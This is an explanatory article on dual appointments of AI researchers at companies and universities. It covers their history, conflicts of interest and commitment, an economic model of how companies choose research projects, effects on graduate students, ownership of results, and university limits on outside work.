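# Dual Appointments Between AI Companies and Universities and Their Effects on Safety Research

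## What a dual appointment is

A researcher with a dual appointment holds paid posts at both a company and a university and divides working time between them. Professors of medicine, law and business have long worked this way. In artificial intelligence (AI), the arrangement spread during the 2010s, when technology companies began to build research laboratories and many of the people qualified to staff them were professors. Dual appointments matter to AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, because a few companies build the most capable models and decide who may examine them closely. These frontier developers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A professor with a second post at one of them can examine its models closely, but is also paid by the company.

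Yuke Zhu, who works on robot learning, is a current example of a dual appointment outside safety research. He is an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directs a robotics lab with seven PhD students, according to the university's listing. He also co-leads a group at the chip maker NVIDIA that builds general-purpose AI models for robots, according to the *RAS 2025 ICRA Brochure* (2025), an awards brochure from the engineering society IEEE RAS. NVIDIA Research lists his name first on GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots from 2025.

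How researchers split their time between the two jobs is seldom public. The best-known figure dates from 2018, when Yann LeCun was both chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta) and a professor at New York University (NYU). According to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*, he spent 80% of his time at the company, which left the equivalent of one working day a week for the university.

On published papers, a dual appointment usually appears as a dual affiliation, with both the company and the university under the author's name. This is uncommon across science as a whole. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an earlier study of 22 million articles, which found that among authors with several affiliations, at most 4.6% in any discipline combined a university with a company, although more than a fifth of the affiliations were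 unknown. Bosten and Kleinberg also counted company authors in research on language processing and found at least one on 27.65% of 58,687 papers. This figure measures company co-authorship, so it includes papers by a Google engineer and a Stanford professor even if neither has ever held two posts.

### Neighbouring arrangements

Professors have other ties to companies that look much like dual appointments from outside, and a finding about one kind of tie may not hold for the others.

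A consultant stays a full-time university employee and is paid to advise a company for a limited number of days. Under industrial leave, a professor works for a company for a fixed period, usually full time, and keeps the right to return. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington took this kind of leave in 2018 to work at the hedge fund D.E. Shaw. With a courtesy title, a company employee receives an unpaid university position, such as adjunct professor, and may give lectures or help advise students.

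In company-funded university research, the company pays for a project or a student, and the professor keeps working for the university without taking a second job. Google's work with the University of Chicago on trustworthy AI is broadly of this kind. In a full move, the professor resigns from the university. According to Axios, the most famous case came in 2015, when Uber emptied Carnegie Mellon University's robotics lab.

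Contracts differ, so the table gives only the usual terms.

| Arrangement | Employer | Share of time at the company | Who supervises students | Who can restrict publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual appointment | Company and university | Part of the week; 80% for LeCun in 2018 | The professor, in the university post | The company, for company work |
| Consulting | University | A limited number of days | The professor | The client, for the consulting work |
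| Industrial leave | Company, while the university holds the post open | Usually all | Colleagues, or the professor at a distance | The company, for work during the leave |
| Courtesy title | Company | All or nearly all | University staff, sometimes with the title-holder's help | The company |
| Company-funded university research | University | None | The professor | The university team decides, but the contract may let the funder see a paper first |
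| Full move | Company | All | New advisers at the university | The company |

The last column refers to publication review, in which a company checks a paper before release and can approve, delay, change or stop it. In most of these arrangements it is fairly clear whose rules apply to a given piece of work, but a dual appointment makes this harder. A professor may have an idea at the company on Tuesday that a PhD student needs on Friday, and the contracts have to specify which employer owns it.

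It can also be hard to tell from outside which arrangement a person has. The South China Morning Post reported that Banghua Zhu joined NVIDIA as a principal research scientist while his LinkedIn profile showed an assistant professorship at the University of Washington. This is equally consistent with a dual appointment and a leave of absence. Studies that rely on online profiles or the affiliations listed in papers have the same problem.

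### From part-time posts to leave

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, took an early dual appointment in 2013, when Google bought his start-up and he began splitting his time between the company and the university. At the end of that year, Facebook hired LeCun to build a laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and he kept his professorship at NYU.

In July 2018 Facebook presented such deals as a general model. The announcement from Facebook AI Research (FAIR) used the term "dual affiliation" for these jobs and gave examples from several countries. Alongside their FAIR posts, LeCun and Rob Fergus worked at NYU, Joelle Pineau at McGill, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra at Georgia Tech, Lior Wolf at Tel Aviv University, Iasonas Kokkinos at University College London and Pascal Vincent at the Université de Montréal. Among the newer recruits, GeekWire named Luke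 Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington, for a lab in Seattle, and Abhinav Gupta and Jessica Hodgins of Carnegie Mellon, for one in Pittsburgh. Axios put the total at a dozen or more.

The professors were to keep teaching, advising students and publishing regularly. Facebook promised millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from, and support for PhD students working with FAIR researchers or on topics of interest to FAIR. LeCun, answering complaints about a brain drain, told reporters that the company took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. Still, the professors' work for the company took up a large share of their week. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who joined in 2018, spent most of his time at Facebook while still advising students. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit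 laboratory in Seattle, suggested an even split instead of 80-20.

By 2025 professors disagreed about whether companies still offered dual appointments as readily. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and FAIR let established academics keep a university post at least part-time before ChatGPT was released. Some of the professors interviewed for the article had seen no change since then, but Anasse Bari of NYU saw a decline and blamed "intense talent competition, with companies offering millions of dollars for full-time commitment". Meta was reportedly offering some experienced researchers seven- or eight-figure pay at the time, while professors' salaries averaged $155,000.

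Bari also pointed to a shift towards proprietary work, which probably matters as much as the money. The 2018 model depended on openness. A FAIR researcher could discuss the week's results with students because FAIR planned to publish them anyway. At a company that keeps its methods secret, the same researcher has to be careful in every conversation on campus, and a full leave of a year or two is simpler for everybody.

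Reports from 2026 that give the terms of a hire tend to describe the professor as on leave. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March on leave, according to 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. In September, Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said she worried about losing professors to AI laboratories. Two of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

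For other hires the terms are less clear. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a job in OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning his field's top prize. It is unclear from the announcement whether he will keep his professorship. The shift towards leave is plausible, but these reports describe individual cases and can't show how common leave is compared with part-time posts.

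Professors who take leave to work at an AI company may not return to their university. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who went to AI laboratories on leave to stay there, because after using a company's resources they would find it very hard to go back to research with graduate students who have little computing power. If he is right, many of these leaves will end in permanent departures, whereas a dual appointment at least keeps the professor on campus for part of the week.

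Company posts can end quickly too, so it is useful for a professor to have a university post to fall back on. In June 2026 Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and one of the most cited researchers in computer security, joined Meta as a vice president of AI research. So did Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, two professors with whom Song had founded the security company Virtue AI, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. In July it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching at Stanford or take full leave. By early October Meta had parted ways with Virtue AI. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*.

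The best-known dual appointment has also ended. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and now has his own company, AMI Labs, with $1.03 billion in funding. AMI builds "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. LeCun considers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, a dead end, as he explained at a conference covered in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In 2025, FAIR, since renamed Fundamental AI Research, became part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the new division that Song joined.

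### Two kinds of conflict

Universities usually have two concerns about outside work. The first is conflict of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg use a definition by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, under which a person has a conflict of interest if they have to exercise judgement on somebody else's behalf and have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than normal. The interest may be money, loyalty or affection.

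Suppose a professor owns shares in an AI company, and a conference asks them to review a paper reporting that the company's newest model deceives its testers. The professor has a conflict of interest as soon as the request arrives. Even a fair review would not remove it, because a conflict of interest is defined by a person's situation and not by what they then do. Bosten and Kleinberg therefore hold that every academic who also has a company affiliation has a conflict of interest, though they do not call this a problem in itself. Their strict standard identifies people whose judgement might be biased, but it can't be used to work out how many of them were ever biased in practice.

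Conflict of commitment arises when outside work takes time and effort that a professor owes to students, teaching or the department. It can occur even when nobody doubts the professor's judgement. A student may need comments on a thesis chapter in the same week that the company wants a model finished, and the professor may have only one university day to give them. Facebook said in 2018 that its grants would free professors from fundraising and leave them more time for students. Grant applications do take up a great deal of academic time, but avoiding them can only free hours within the university's share of the week. Disclosure does little here either, because although it lets readers discount a review by someone who holds shares, it doesn't give students any more of their adviser's time.

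### Safety research and internal access

AI safety research includes work on making systems behave as their developers intend, testing them for dangerous behaviour and understanding how they work inside. Some of it is theoretical or needs only a published model. Much of the rest depends on internal access, meaning the use of a company's unreleased models, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour), training data, usage records or computing power.

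An outsider with an ordinary account can show that a model gives dangerous advice by asking it questions and reading its answers. A researcher needs the model's weights to trace the advice to a mechanism inside it. Testing whether a change in training would have prevented the advice requires the training data and enough computing power to train the model again, and catching the fault before release requires access to the unreleased version. Models with openly available weights allow some of this work, but usually without the original training data, and the results may not apply to a developer's most capable system.

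Universities can seldom build large machine-learning models on their own. Academic laboratories working alone developed about 65% of such models in the early 2010s and fewer than 10% in the 2020s, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. According to the same article, when the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she was explicit that she wanted the data, computing power and budget that safety research on frontier models requires. A grant or occasional consulting rarely provides all of these. An employment contract can, and it usually also gives the company a say over what the researcher may publish about its models.

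## The arguments for and against, and a model of the trade-off

In the summer of 2018 professors argued in public about whether universities should accept this exchange. Yann LeCun defended Facebook's dual appointments by saying that medicine and law had set a precedent, that the recruits continued to teach, and that Facebook recruited no more than one or two people per university. In a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", computer science professors Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued that the model harms students and hinders research and innovation, according to Axios. Other academics made more specific objections that bear on each of LeCun's points.

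### LeCun's premises and the objections to them

In the announcement from Facebook AI Research, LeCun compared dual appointments with arrangements in medicine and law. The comparison is accurate with respect to contracts, since many professors in those fields have a second paid job. But a professor of surgery may spend that job operating on patients, and a law professor may spend it representing clients. Facebook's recruits did research in both jobs, so the company had a direct interest in the kind of work the university employed them to do.

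Medical journals also require authors to disclose much more about their financial interests than computing does, according to *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Morrisett, Patel and colleagues, 2019), a report based on interviews with senior people in universities, companies and government. The report raised concerns that a company post could affect how a professor evaluates a competitor's research, and that an audience might not know whether the professor was speaking for the company. The medical precedent therefore supports dual appointments with medical-style disclosure better than it supports the ones computing had at the time.

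Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, supported LeCun on teaching. He said in a university announcement that both of Facebook's recruits there would continue their work on campus and help educate future AI scientists. Moore was not a neutral judge, since he was welcoming a new Facebook laboratory to the city at the time.

How much dual appointees teach depends on how they split their time. They usually gave the company 20, 50 or 80 percent of it, LeCun said in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Facebook says its AI lab on CMU campus won't distract from robotics* (2018). Twenty percent is about one day a week, which professors had commonly spent on consulting before, so it is easy to believe that they keep teaching at that level, but harder at 50 or 80 percent. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), a Harvard Business School study of dual-affiliated researchers, cites a 2019 profile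 that described Joelle Pineau of McGill, one of Facebook's own examples, as spending half her time on university research but no longer teaching.

Professors also recruit students, plan courses and sit on committees, and when one is away for half the week, colleagues have to take over some of this work. A computer vision professor interviewed in RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2020 Daily* (2020) considered dual affiliation positive overall, but described "quiet frustration" among faculty in other areas who were doing a disproportionate share of the service work. Morrisett and colleagues also heard complaints from some students about access to their advisers.

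Facebook may have kept to the limit on recruits per university that LeCun described to GeekWire and other reporters without much helping departments, because other companies were also hiring. In *Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You*, a 2019 Bloomberg Opinion column, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Ariel Procaccia counted 11 tenured professors of robotics, machine learning and language processing at the University of Washington. Eight of them were on leave or spending at least half their time at one of six other employers. If each of the six had followed Facebook's rule and taken one or two people, they could still have taken all eight.

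Procaccia compared the employers to herders who overgraze a shared pasture. Each gains by hiring a professor, but all of them depend on the PhD students whom professors train. The count mixes leave with part-time work, and it includes the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which Procaccia thought it somewhat unfair to group with the companies. Procaccia did not blame dual appointments. The column called splitting the week while carrying out the usual academic duties the "most sustainable model", somewhere between outright poaching and grants with no strings attached. This seems right for any one professor who would otherwise leave, but the effect on a department depends on the total hired across all employers, which no single company can control by limiting its own hiring.

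The objection about research mainly concerns who picks the questions. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might want to know whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. But Jitendra Malik, who had joined Facebook that year, said that researchers there set their own agendas and that the company did not stop them from publishing results that reflected poorly on it. LeCun likewise told the Post-Gazette that Facebook published its laboratory's research openly and, by agreement, let universities do essentially whatever they liked with the intellectual property.

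Both men may have described the laboratory accurately, but these freedoms lasted only as long as they suited the company's plans. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Smith (2025) read LeCun's planned exit the following month as a sign of a disagreement partly about the role of research in an industry "increasingly driven by competitive product timelines". After leaving Meta, LeCun remained a professor at New York University while chairing his new company, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*.

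A better argument for dual appointments was the cost of the research. When Morrisett and colleagues wrote, renting the computers to train one large language model cost tens of thousands of dollars, and few if any professors could work at that scale without a company. The critics who spoke to Axios would have preferred companies to fund university research through endowed chairs, fellowships and grants. This funding keeps professors on campus full time, but it doesn't give them access inside the company, and it has its own risks. The professor in the RSIP Vision interview called large-scale funding from technology companies "a level of temptation that is unprecedented in our field". Dual appointments still have defenders, and the Computing Research Association's *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (2024) lists them among the workable solutions.

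### What companies pay for

Economists describe the disagreement between DeDeo and Malik as a question of price. Yue builds on two ideas from this literature. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein argued in 2008 that scientists who join a firm give up the right to choose their projects in exchange for higher wages. On this view, the firm hires researchers largely because it can direct them to topics it values. Scott Stern's 2004 work is about the right to publish, for which scientists may accept lower pay.

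Suppose a scientist would work for $200,000 a year with complete freedom, but would want another $50,000 to let somebody else choose the projects and another $30,000 to give up publishing. A company that chooses the projects but allows publication has to offer at least $250,000. A company that also forbids publication has to offer at least $280,000, and will do so if secrecy is worth more than $30,000 a year to it.

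LeCun explained Facebook's openness in much the same way. He told The Next Web (2020) that the currency of a scientist is intellectual impact, and that the best scientists will not join a company that forbids them to talk about their work. He was not worried about rivals copying the research, because much of its value depended on Facebook's ability to deploy it in its own services. In terms of the example, secrecy was worth less to Facebook than it would have cost in wages. A company that sells access to its models may reach a different conclusion. By 2025, AI researchers' pay was high enough to compensate them for considerable limits on discussing their work, although high pay alone does not show that a company is paying for such limits.

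A professor with a dual appointment makes this bargain for only part of their working time. They give up the choice of project, and perhaps the right to publish, in exchange for pay during their time at the company, and keep both during their time at the university. This could let the company pay less for secrecy, since someone who can publish their university work may mind less about being unable to publish their company work.

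### Yue's model

Yue turned these ideas into a small mathematical model of how the same researcher's papers would differ between a university and a company. The researcher comes up with several project ideas, then chooses one and carries it out. Each idea has a positive scientific value, S, and a positive value to the firm, F.

At the university, the researcher picks the project with the highest S, because academic scientists are assumed to want scientific credit, while at the company the researcher picks the one with the highest F. The company may bring this about through contracts, or less formally through the teams it assembles and the tools it provides.

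The last step of the model adds resources. The quality of the finished paper is S at the university and R times S at the company, where R measures how much the company's data, computers and engineers add. R is the same for every project. Company work therefore loses scientific quality through the choice of project and gains it through R, and the company produces the better paper if the gain exceeds the loss.

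The loss from letting the company choose the project depends on the correlation between S and F. If the two always rise together, both rules select the same project and any R above 1 puts the company ahead. If they always move in opposite directions, the company picks the project with the lowest S, and R has to be large to make up for it.

Four predictions follow:

- With a large enough R, company papers are better on average.
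- With a large enough R, the company's advantage is greater among the very best papers than among middling ones.
- The advantage grows with the firm's resources.
- Company papers lie closer to the firm's commercial interests.

The second is the least obvious. University researchers always take their best scientific idea, so S varies little across their projects. Company researchers choose by F, so S varies widely across theirs, and occasionally a project with a high F also has a high S. In those cases the firm's choice loses no scientific value, and the resources still multiply the result.

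Yue's example is a 2015 paper that Geoffrey Hinton wrote with colleagues at Google on distillation, a way to make a large model smaller and cheaper to run while keeping most of its performance. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier. Google wanted efficient models for uses such as mobile phones, and Hinton's team could use the company's private speech and image data to show that the method worked for neural networks at scale. The first conference they sent the paper to rejected it, but by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations. Yue also tested the four predictions on publication records and found that company involvement increased citations on average.

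### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Yue. A researcher has three ideas, A, B and C, and later thinks of a fourth, D, a safety finding that would embarrass the company. The last column gives the quality each paper would have if the company carried out the project with R = 2.

| Project | Scientific value (S) | Value to the firm (F) | Quality at the company if R = 2 |
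|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 12 | 1 | 24 |

With only the first three ideas, the university researcher picks A and produces a paper worth 10, while the company researcher picks B and produces one worth 7R. The company's paper is worth more when R exceeds about 1.43. For example, it is worth 8.4 at R = 1.2 and 14 at R = 2.

When D is added to the list, the university researcher switches to it and produces 12, while the company researcher stays with B. The company now needs an R above about 1.71 to be ahead. At R = 2, it still leads by 14 to 12, so company research is better if judged by the quality of the two papers. But the company never does D, even though D would be worth 24 with its resources, more than anything else in the table.

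Now suppose that D needs internal access, for example to an unreleased model. The university researcher can't do it and goes back to A. The comparison becomes 14 to 10. The company's lead has grown because nobody outside can do the most valuable project. No publication record would show this, since neither institution publishes D.

This also makes it less plausible that R is the same for every project. Without this kind of access, the quality of D is zero, so the access is closer to a requirement than a multiplier. For a purely theoretical safety project, by contrast, the company's resources might add nothing, and R would be close to 1.

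Under the university's rule, academic freedom keeps the firm's interests out of the decision, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone picks the project most useful for safety. S stands for scientific credit, which Yue measures by citations, and a finding can matter greatly to the public without impressing other scientists. If D had an S of 8, the university researcher would prefer A even with full access.

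### Testing the assumptions

Yue assumes that firms steer researchers towards some projects but do not stop them from publishing the results. This assumption fits poorly with the paper's own review of earlier research, which mentions committees that oversee publication, pressure to turn discoveries into protected intellectual property, and evidence that industry sponsorship limits public disclosure.

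The result depends on this assumption. In the example with A, B and C and R = 2, the company's finished paper is worth 14 and the university's 10. If the company blocks papers at random, its average published output falls below the university's once it blocks more than about 29% of them. Blocking papers because of their results would do more harm. If a company tests a method for catching dishonest model behaviour on ten systems, succeeds on six and publishes only those six, readers will think the method always works, even though every published result may be correct.

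The model also requires F to be positive, so even the embarrassing project D is worth a little to the firm. A negative F would not change the choice of project for a single researcher, which would still be B, but it matters for a company with many researchers. If F is 1, the company will staff D after B, C and A, because a small gain is better than none. If F is −5, it will never do D, however many people it hires, and it has a reason to keep others from doing it too.

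F may also differ before and after publication. A company has good reason to find a dangerous fault in its own model, since the fault could harm customers and lead to lawsuits. Suppose knowing about the fault is worth 6 to the company and publishing it is worth -7. The company gains by investigating and loses by publishing, so it will do D and keep the paper to itself. Users of that model are safer, but a competitor whose model has the same fault learns nothing. A single F can't represent this case, which is probably common in safety research.

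The last assumption, that a researcher works under one rule at a time, fits a full-time professor or a full-time employee reasonably well. But a dual appointee works under both rules in the same week and may have some say over which rule covers each idea.

### Sorting projects between two posts

In the example, a dual appointee would do well to take B to the company and D to the university, provided D needs no internal access. Suppose each project takes a full-time year and the professor splits the time evenly. Half of B at R = 2 is worth 7 and half of D is worth 6, for a total of 13, between the university's 12 and the company's 14. By this count, a dual appointment is worth the average of the two full-time jobs, and its main effect is on which projects get done. Half of the work on D gets done, whereas all of it would be done if the professor stayed at the university and none if the professor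 moved fully to the company. LeCun and "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" could therefore both be right, about professors who would otherwise have made different choices.

Sorting also makes it hard to measure the effect of company resources. If the professor takes A, the best of the first three ideas, to the company, the paper is worth 20. If the university then gets B, that paper is worth 7, so company resources appear to nearly triple a paper's value, although R is only 2. Sending awkward but important ideas to the university would instead make the effect look smaller than it is.

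Yue addresses this problem. Professors probably don't finish a paper and then decide which employer to put on it, because they work in teams that form within one institution. AI researchers also told Yue that people with two affiliations carefully manage the boundary between their projects because they worry that the company might interfere with university ideas. Their caution makes relabelling unlikely, but it is also evidence that they deliberately choose which projects to do at each employer. Yue replies that researchers would take their scientifically better ideas to a company only if its resources improved them, so this kind of sorting would itself imply that the resources help. The reply is persuasive about whether the resources help, but less so about how much. However, Yue's estimates fell only moderately in two checks for sorting.

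So far the professor's university choices have depended on S alone. Someone whose salary or shares come from the company might give some weight to F on university days too. Suppose the professor picks the project with the highest S + wF, where w is the weight given to the firm's interests. If D has an F of 1, it stays the first choice until w passes about 0.63. If its F is −5, A becomes the first choice once w passes about 0.29. So a mild loyalty that would hardly affect most academic decisions can be enough to make the professor pass over a project that hurts the employer. Even a professor with a w of zero has a conflict of interest by Bosten and Kleinberg's strict standard.

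Pineau's case shows that companies may also fund the university side of a dual appointment. According to the profile in Yue's study, she tended to work on healthcare at McGill, with research funding from Google, Samsung and Huawei. Working on a different subject in each post is a sensible way to keep the two separate, but it would help a safety researcher less, because their university research is often about the company's own models.

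For such a researcher, the decisive contract term is whether internal access can be used outside company work. If it can't, D remains impossible, because the researcher isn't free to choose D in the company post and lacks the necessary access in the university post. If the professor may use the access in university research and publish without the company's approval, D becomes possible and could be worth up to 24 for a full year's work. A company that expects D to cost it money has little reason to offer this, so the professor or the university would have to bargain for it before signing.

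## University rules and interviews on time, students and ownership

Contracts between professors and companies are rarely public, so outsiders seldom learn what either side got. One of the few accounts comes from Morrisett and colleagues, who spent the year before June 2019 interviewing academics, company staff and officials about posts at companies. They did the interviews for the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States. Many universities also publish their rules on outside work, which limit what a professor can agree to.

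### The 2019 interviews

Three authors from universities and one from Microsoft wanted to know whether relationships between universities and companies had changed, what the effects might be, how to make these relationships good for both sides, and what guidelines would protect students and academic freedom. They began with self-driving vehicles and then moved to AI, health and networked devices.

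Interviewees said that more professors were holding posts at both companies and universities. Professors used to work for a company one day a week, plus the summer. By 2019 they often split the week evenly, or even spent four days at the company and one at the university. Many of the posts had no end date. Even professors who worked for a company only one day a week were signing employee contracts, with some non-disclosure and non-compete terms. They worked the same hours as traditional consultants, but their duty of secrecy also applied on the other four days, when they were talking to students.

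Morrisett and colleagues admit that they lack "detailed objective measures" of these trends, and they don't count professors, departments or contracts. The splits match the ones LeCun gave for Facebook in 2018, so such posts existed, but neither account shows how common each split was. The interviews also predate the intense competition for AI researchers in the mid-2020s.

### Effects on graduate students

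A professor with one university day a week has less time for every student, and may spend most of it on those who work on company problems. Morrisett and colleagues heard of complaints about access to advisers from students who weren't working on company problems, and add that students may choose company-related topics to get more time with their adviser.

This can happen without anyone behaving badly, since the professor doesn't assign the topic and the company doesn't ask for it. In the terms of Yue's model, the student gives weight to a project's value to the firm, even though the firm pays the student nothing. But this is an anecdote, and probably a second-hand one, since the paper's acknowledgments name 17 people who gave input and describe none of them as a student. The paper also doesn't report how many students complained, or whether students of other busy professors complain just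 as much.

The professor's own research topics may change too. A company that pays for half of a professor's week expects more than one that pays for a day, and it may want research that serves its products and deadlines. Students can end up doing short-term work for the company instead of slower research that would matter more.

Companies sometimes make up for an adviser's absence by providing a co-supervisor or a replacement supervisor. The student then learns how a company develops technology and what a career there is like. However, the co-supervisor may not be qualified to direct PhD research, or may not notice when the student's interests differ from the company's. Morrisett and colleagues insist that such students are students first and not employees. They note that joint supervision is more common outside the United States, as in the University of Copenhagen's industrial PhD programme.

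A degree can also depend on the company, because the student needs data or computing power that the university doesn't have. This seems most serious for safety research that requires internal access, since a student who loses access to an unreleased model can't get it anywhere else. A thesis takes years, and a company arrangement can end long before it is finished. Meta's arrangement with Virtue AI lasted about four months. The student also has a reason to avoid results that might annoy the company. An adviser with a post at the company may not be much help, because they have an interest in its success and a great deal of power over the student.

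The interviews also showed that some students thought less of university research after watching their advisers become deeply involved with companies, an effect nobody had intended. The paper had so little evidence about undergraduates that it could only list questions, such as whether fewer of them now get to take part in research.

The authors still expected many lasting benefits. Companies can show professors important technical problems they didn't know about, and provide data, computing power and skilled engineers. A professor who leads a company laboratory next to campus can build a larger group than federal grants would pay for, and students and postdoctoral researchers can use the laboratory's resources. The authors also hoped that professors would bring ethical questions into companies whose products reach millions of people. This could help safety, but they give no example of a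 product that changed as a result.

### Who owns the results

Suppose a PhD student develops a method for detecting when a model is lying, and the student's adviser works half the week for an AI company. Morrisett and colleagues found three ways of handling ownership in such cases.

An automatic licence lets the company use whatever the professor's university work produces without paying royalties. The licence is non-exclusive, so others can use the work too. Making it automatic avoids a negotiation over every result, but if a student later starts a business based on a method from that work, one potential customer can already use the method for free.

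Under a carve-out, the professor defines in advance which work belongs to the company, and the university keeps the rest. The work is hard to divide in this case because a lie detector for chatbots could plausibly belong to either.

The third approach is to put everything in the public domain. This leaves no ownership to dispute, but the company's competitors can use the method too. It also works only for results the company is willing to make public, which may rule out anything that reveals details of an unreleased model.

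Whichever approach a university chooses, students need to know about it before they join a laboratory. For instance, a company may have first rights to the laboratory's results, and the authors want professors to explain such restrictions when they recruit.

Stanford's rules are closest to a carve-out. Under Stanford University's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment*, a professor may not promise a company any invention that they conceived or first got working, even partly, in their university role. The company may not receive early or exclusive access to Stanford research. If the professor has an idea at the company and a student first gets it working on campus, Stanford can claim the invention, and the company may also claim it under the professor's employment contract. A professor who describes a student's unpublished lie detector at a company meeting has probably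 broken the rule on early access.

### Limits on outside work

Many universities allow roughly one day of outside work a week. MIT (2025) states the limit as a share of working time, while Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* and UC Merced's *An Overview of APM 025 Conflict of Commitment and Related Policies* count days. UC Merced's page summarises a rule for the whole University of California, including Berkeley. The University of Toronto's *Policy on Conflict of Interest* (1994), which is still in force, sets no fixed maximum.

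| University | Outside work by a full-time professor | Involving the professor's students |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Up to 20% of working time, and no executive roles | Professors should avoid it |
| Stanford | Up to 13 days a quarter, as a consultant and not an employee | Only in rare cases, with written approval |
| Toronto | Approval for more than 20 days on one project or 45 days a year in total | With approval |
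| California | Up to 39 days per academic year, with prior approval for employment | With approval |

The kind of contract can matter as much as the hours. The one-day-a-week employee contracts that the interviewees described would fit within Stanford's time limit, but Stanford bars full-time professors from being employees elsewhere, with rare exceptions that would probably require a leave of absence.

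MIT also requires a professor's outside work to be "separate and distinct" from their research at MIT. In MIT's example, a professor who studies one way of delivering drugs in the body should consult only on entirely different ones. This rule is hard to meet for a safety researcher who takes a company post to study the same problem with better access.

The student rules deal mainly with professors who bring students into their outside work. MIT says that such work mostly serves the professor's interests, and that confidentiality terms may stop the student from publishing. At the University of California, a professor needs the department chair's approval to involve a student, according to UCLA's *2025-26 Annual Conflict of Commitment Memo (APM 025)*. The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020) adds that taking part must not help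 or hurt the student when the professor evaluates them elsewhere.

These rules protect students from becoming cheap labour for a company. They also make it harder for a safety student to share the adviser's internal access, which may be the main benefit a dual appointment could offer them. The rules do little for a student who stays on campus but picks a company-related topic to get more time with the adviser. Stanford's policy comes closest to covering this case, because it forbids professors to let their financial interests influence how they advise students or assign them to projects. But a dean would find it difficult to prove that a student chose a topic because of the adviser's schedule.

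### Four days a week at a company

A Stanford professor who worked four days a week for a company, as LeCun did while he was at New York University, would spend 52 days on company work in a 13-week quarter. This is four times the limit for a full-time professor.

Stanford University adjusts the limit for part-time professors. If F is the fraction of a full-time post that the professor holds, the number of consulting days allowed per quarter is:

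13F + (1 − F) × 6 × 13

The first term is the normal allowance, reduced in proportion to the post. The second counts the time the professor doesn't owe the university, at up to six working days a week. With a 20% post, the professor gets 2.6 + 62.4 = 65 days, more than enough for the company job. A 40% post would also be enough under this formula, because it allows exactly the 52 days the job takes. However, Stanford's conflict policy also bars a part-time professor's two jobs from adding up to more than full-time work. The company job takes four days out of five, or 80%, which leaves 20% for the university.

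The professor can therefore comply by giving up four-fifths of the university post. Stanford then doesn't pay for the days the professor works elsewhere, but the professor's students have an adviser for only one day a week. The company work must also be separate and distinct from the professor's Stanford work, so a safety researcher faces much the same problem as at MIT.

At some universities, professors with smaller posts face less oversight of their outside work, so one who spends four days a week at a company may have to tell the university less about it than one who spends a single day there. According to UC Merced, University of California professors with less than a 50% post need no prior approval for an outside job and file no annual report on it. At the University of Toronto, those at 75% or below need no approval for major outside work, and those under 50% file no report, though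 they still need permission to use university resources.

This makes sense if the only concern is conflict of commitment, because the university is paying for less of the professor's time. But a conflict of interest doesn't shrink with the university post, and may even grow, because more of the professor's income now comes from the company. The University of California's separate conflict-of-interest rules apply to everyone, but they deal largely with financial interests in funded research, not with how an adviser's schedule affects students.

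After an audit of foreign influence, the University of California considered extending its outside-work rules to everyone named as key staff on a research proposal, however small their post. Faculty objected to the overall package of changes because of the paperwork and the likely damage to research, entrepreneurship and academic freedom, according to the university's *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023). The version in force since July 2024 only adds a reminder that professors with appointments below 50% must follow the disclosure rules of federal funders. They still don't have to enter outside work in the university's tracking system, according to UCSF's *Issuance of Revised APM 025 effective 7-1-24* (2023). The faculty's objections were reasonable, but the debate was about foreign governments, and a professor below 50% who has an AI company job and no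 federal grant may not have to report the job under either set of rules.

### How long leave can last

A professor who wants to keep a full-time post can take unpaid leave instead, during which Stanford and the University of California do not apply their limits on outside working days. MIT's *Leaves of Absence and Faculty Teaching Relief* (2025) normally allows one year of leave, which a dean can extend to two. Anything longer requires extraordinary circumstances and the provost's approval. Stanford normally allows professors on nine-month appointments six quarters of leave of any kind in seven years, according to Stanford Medicine's *Leave Policies*.

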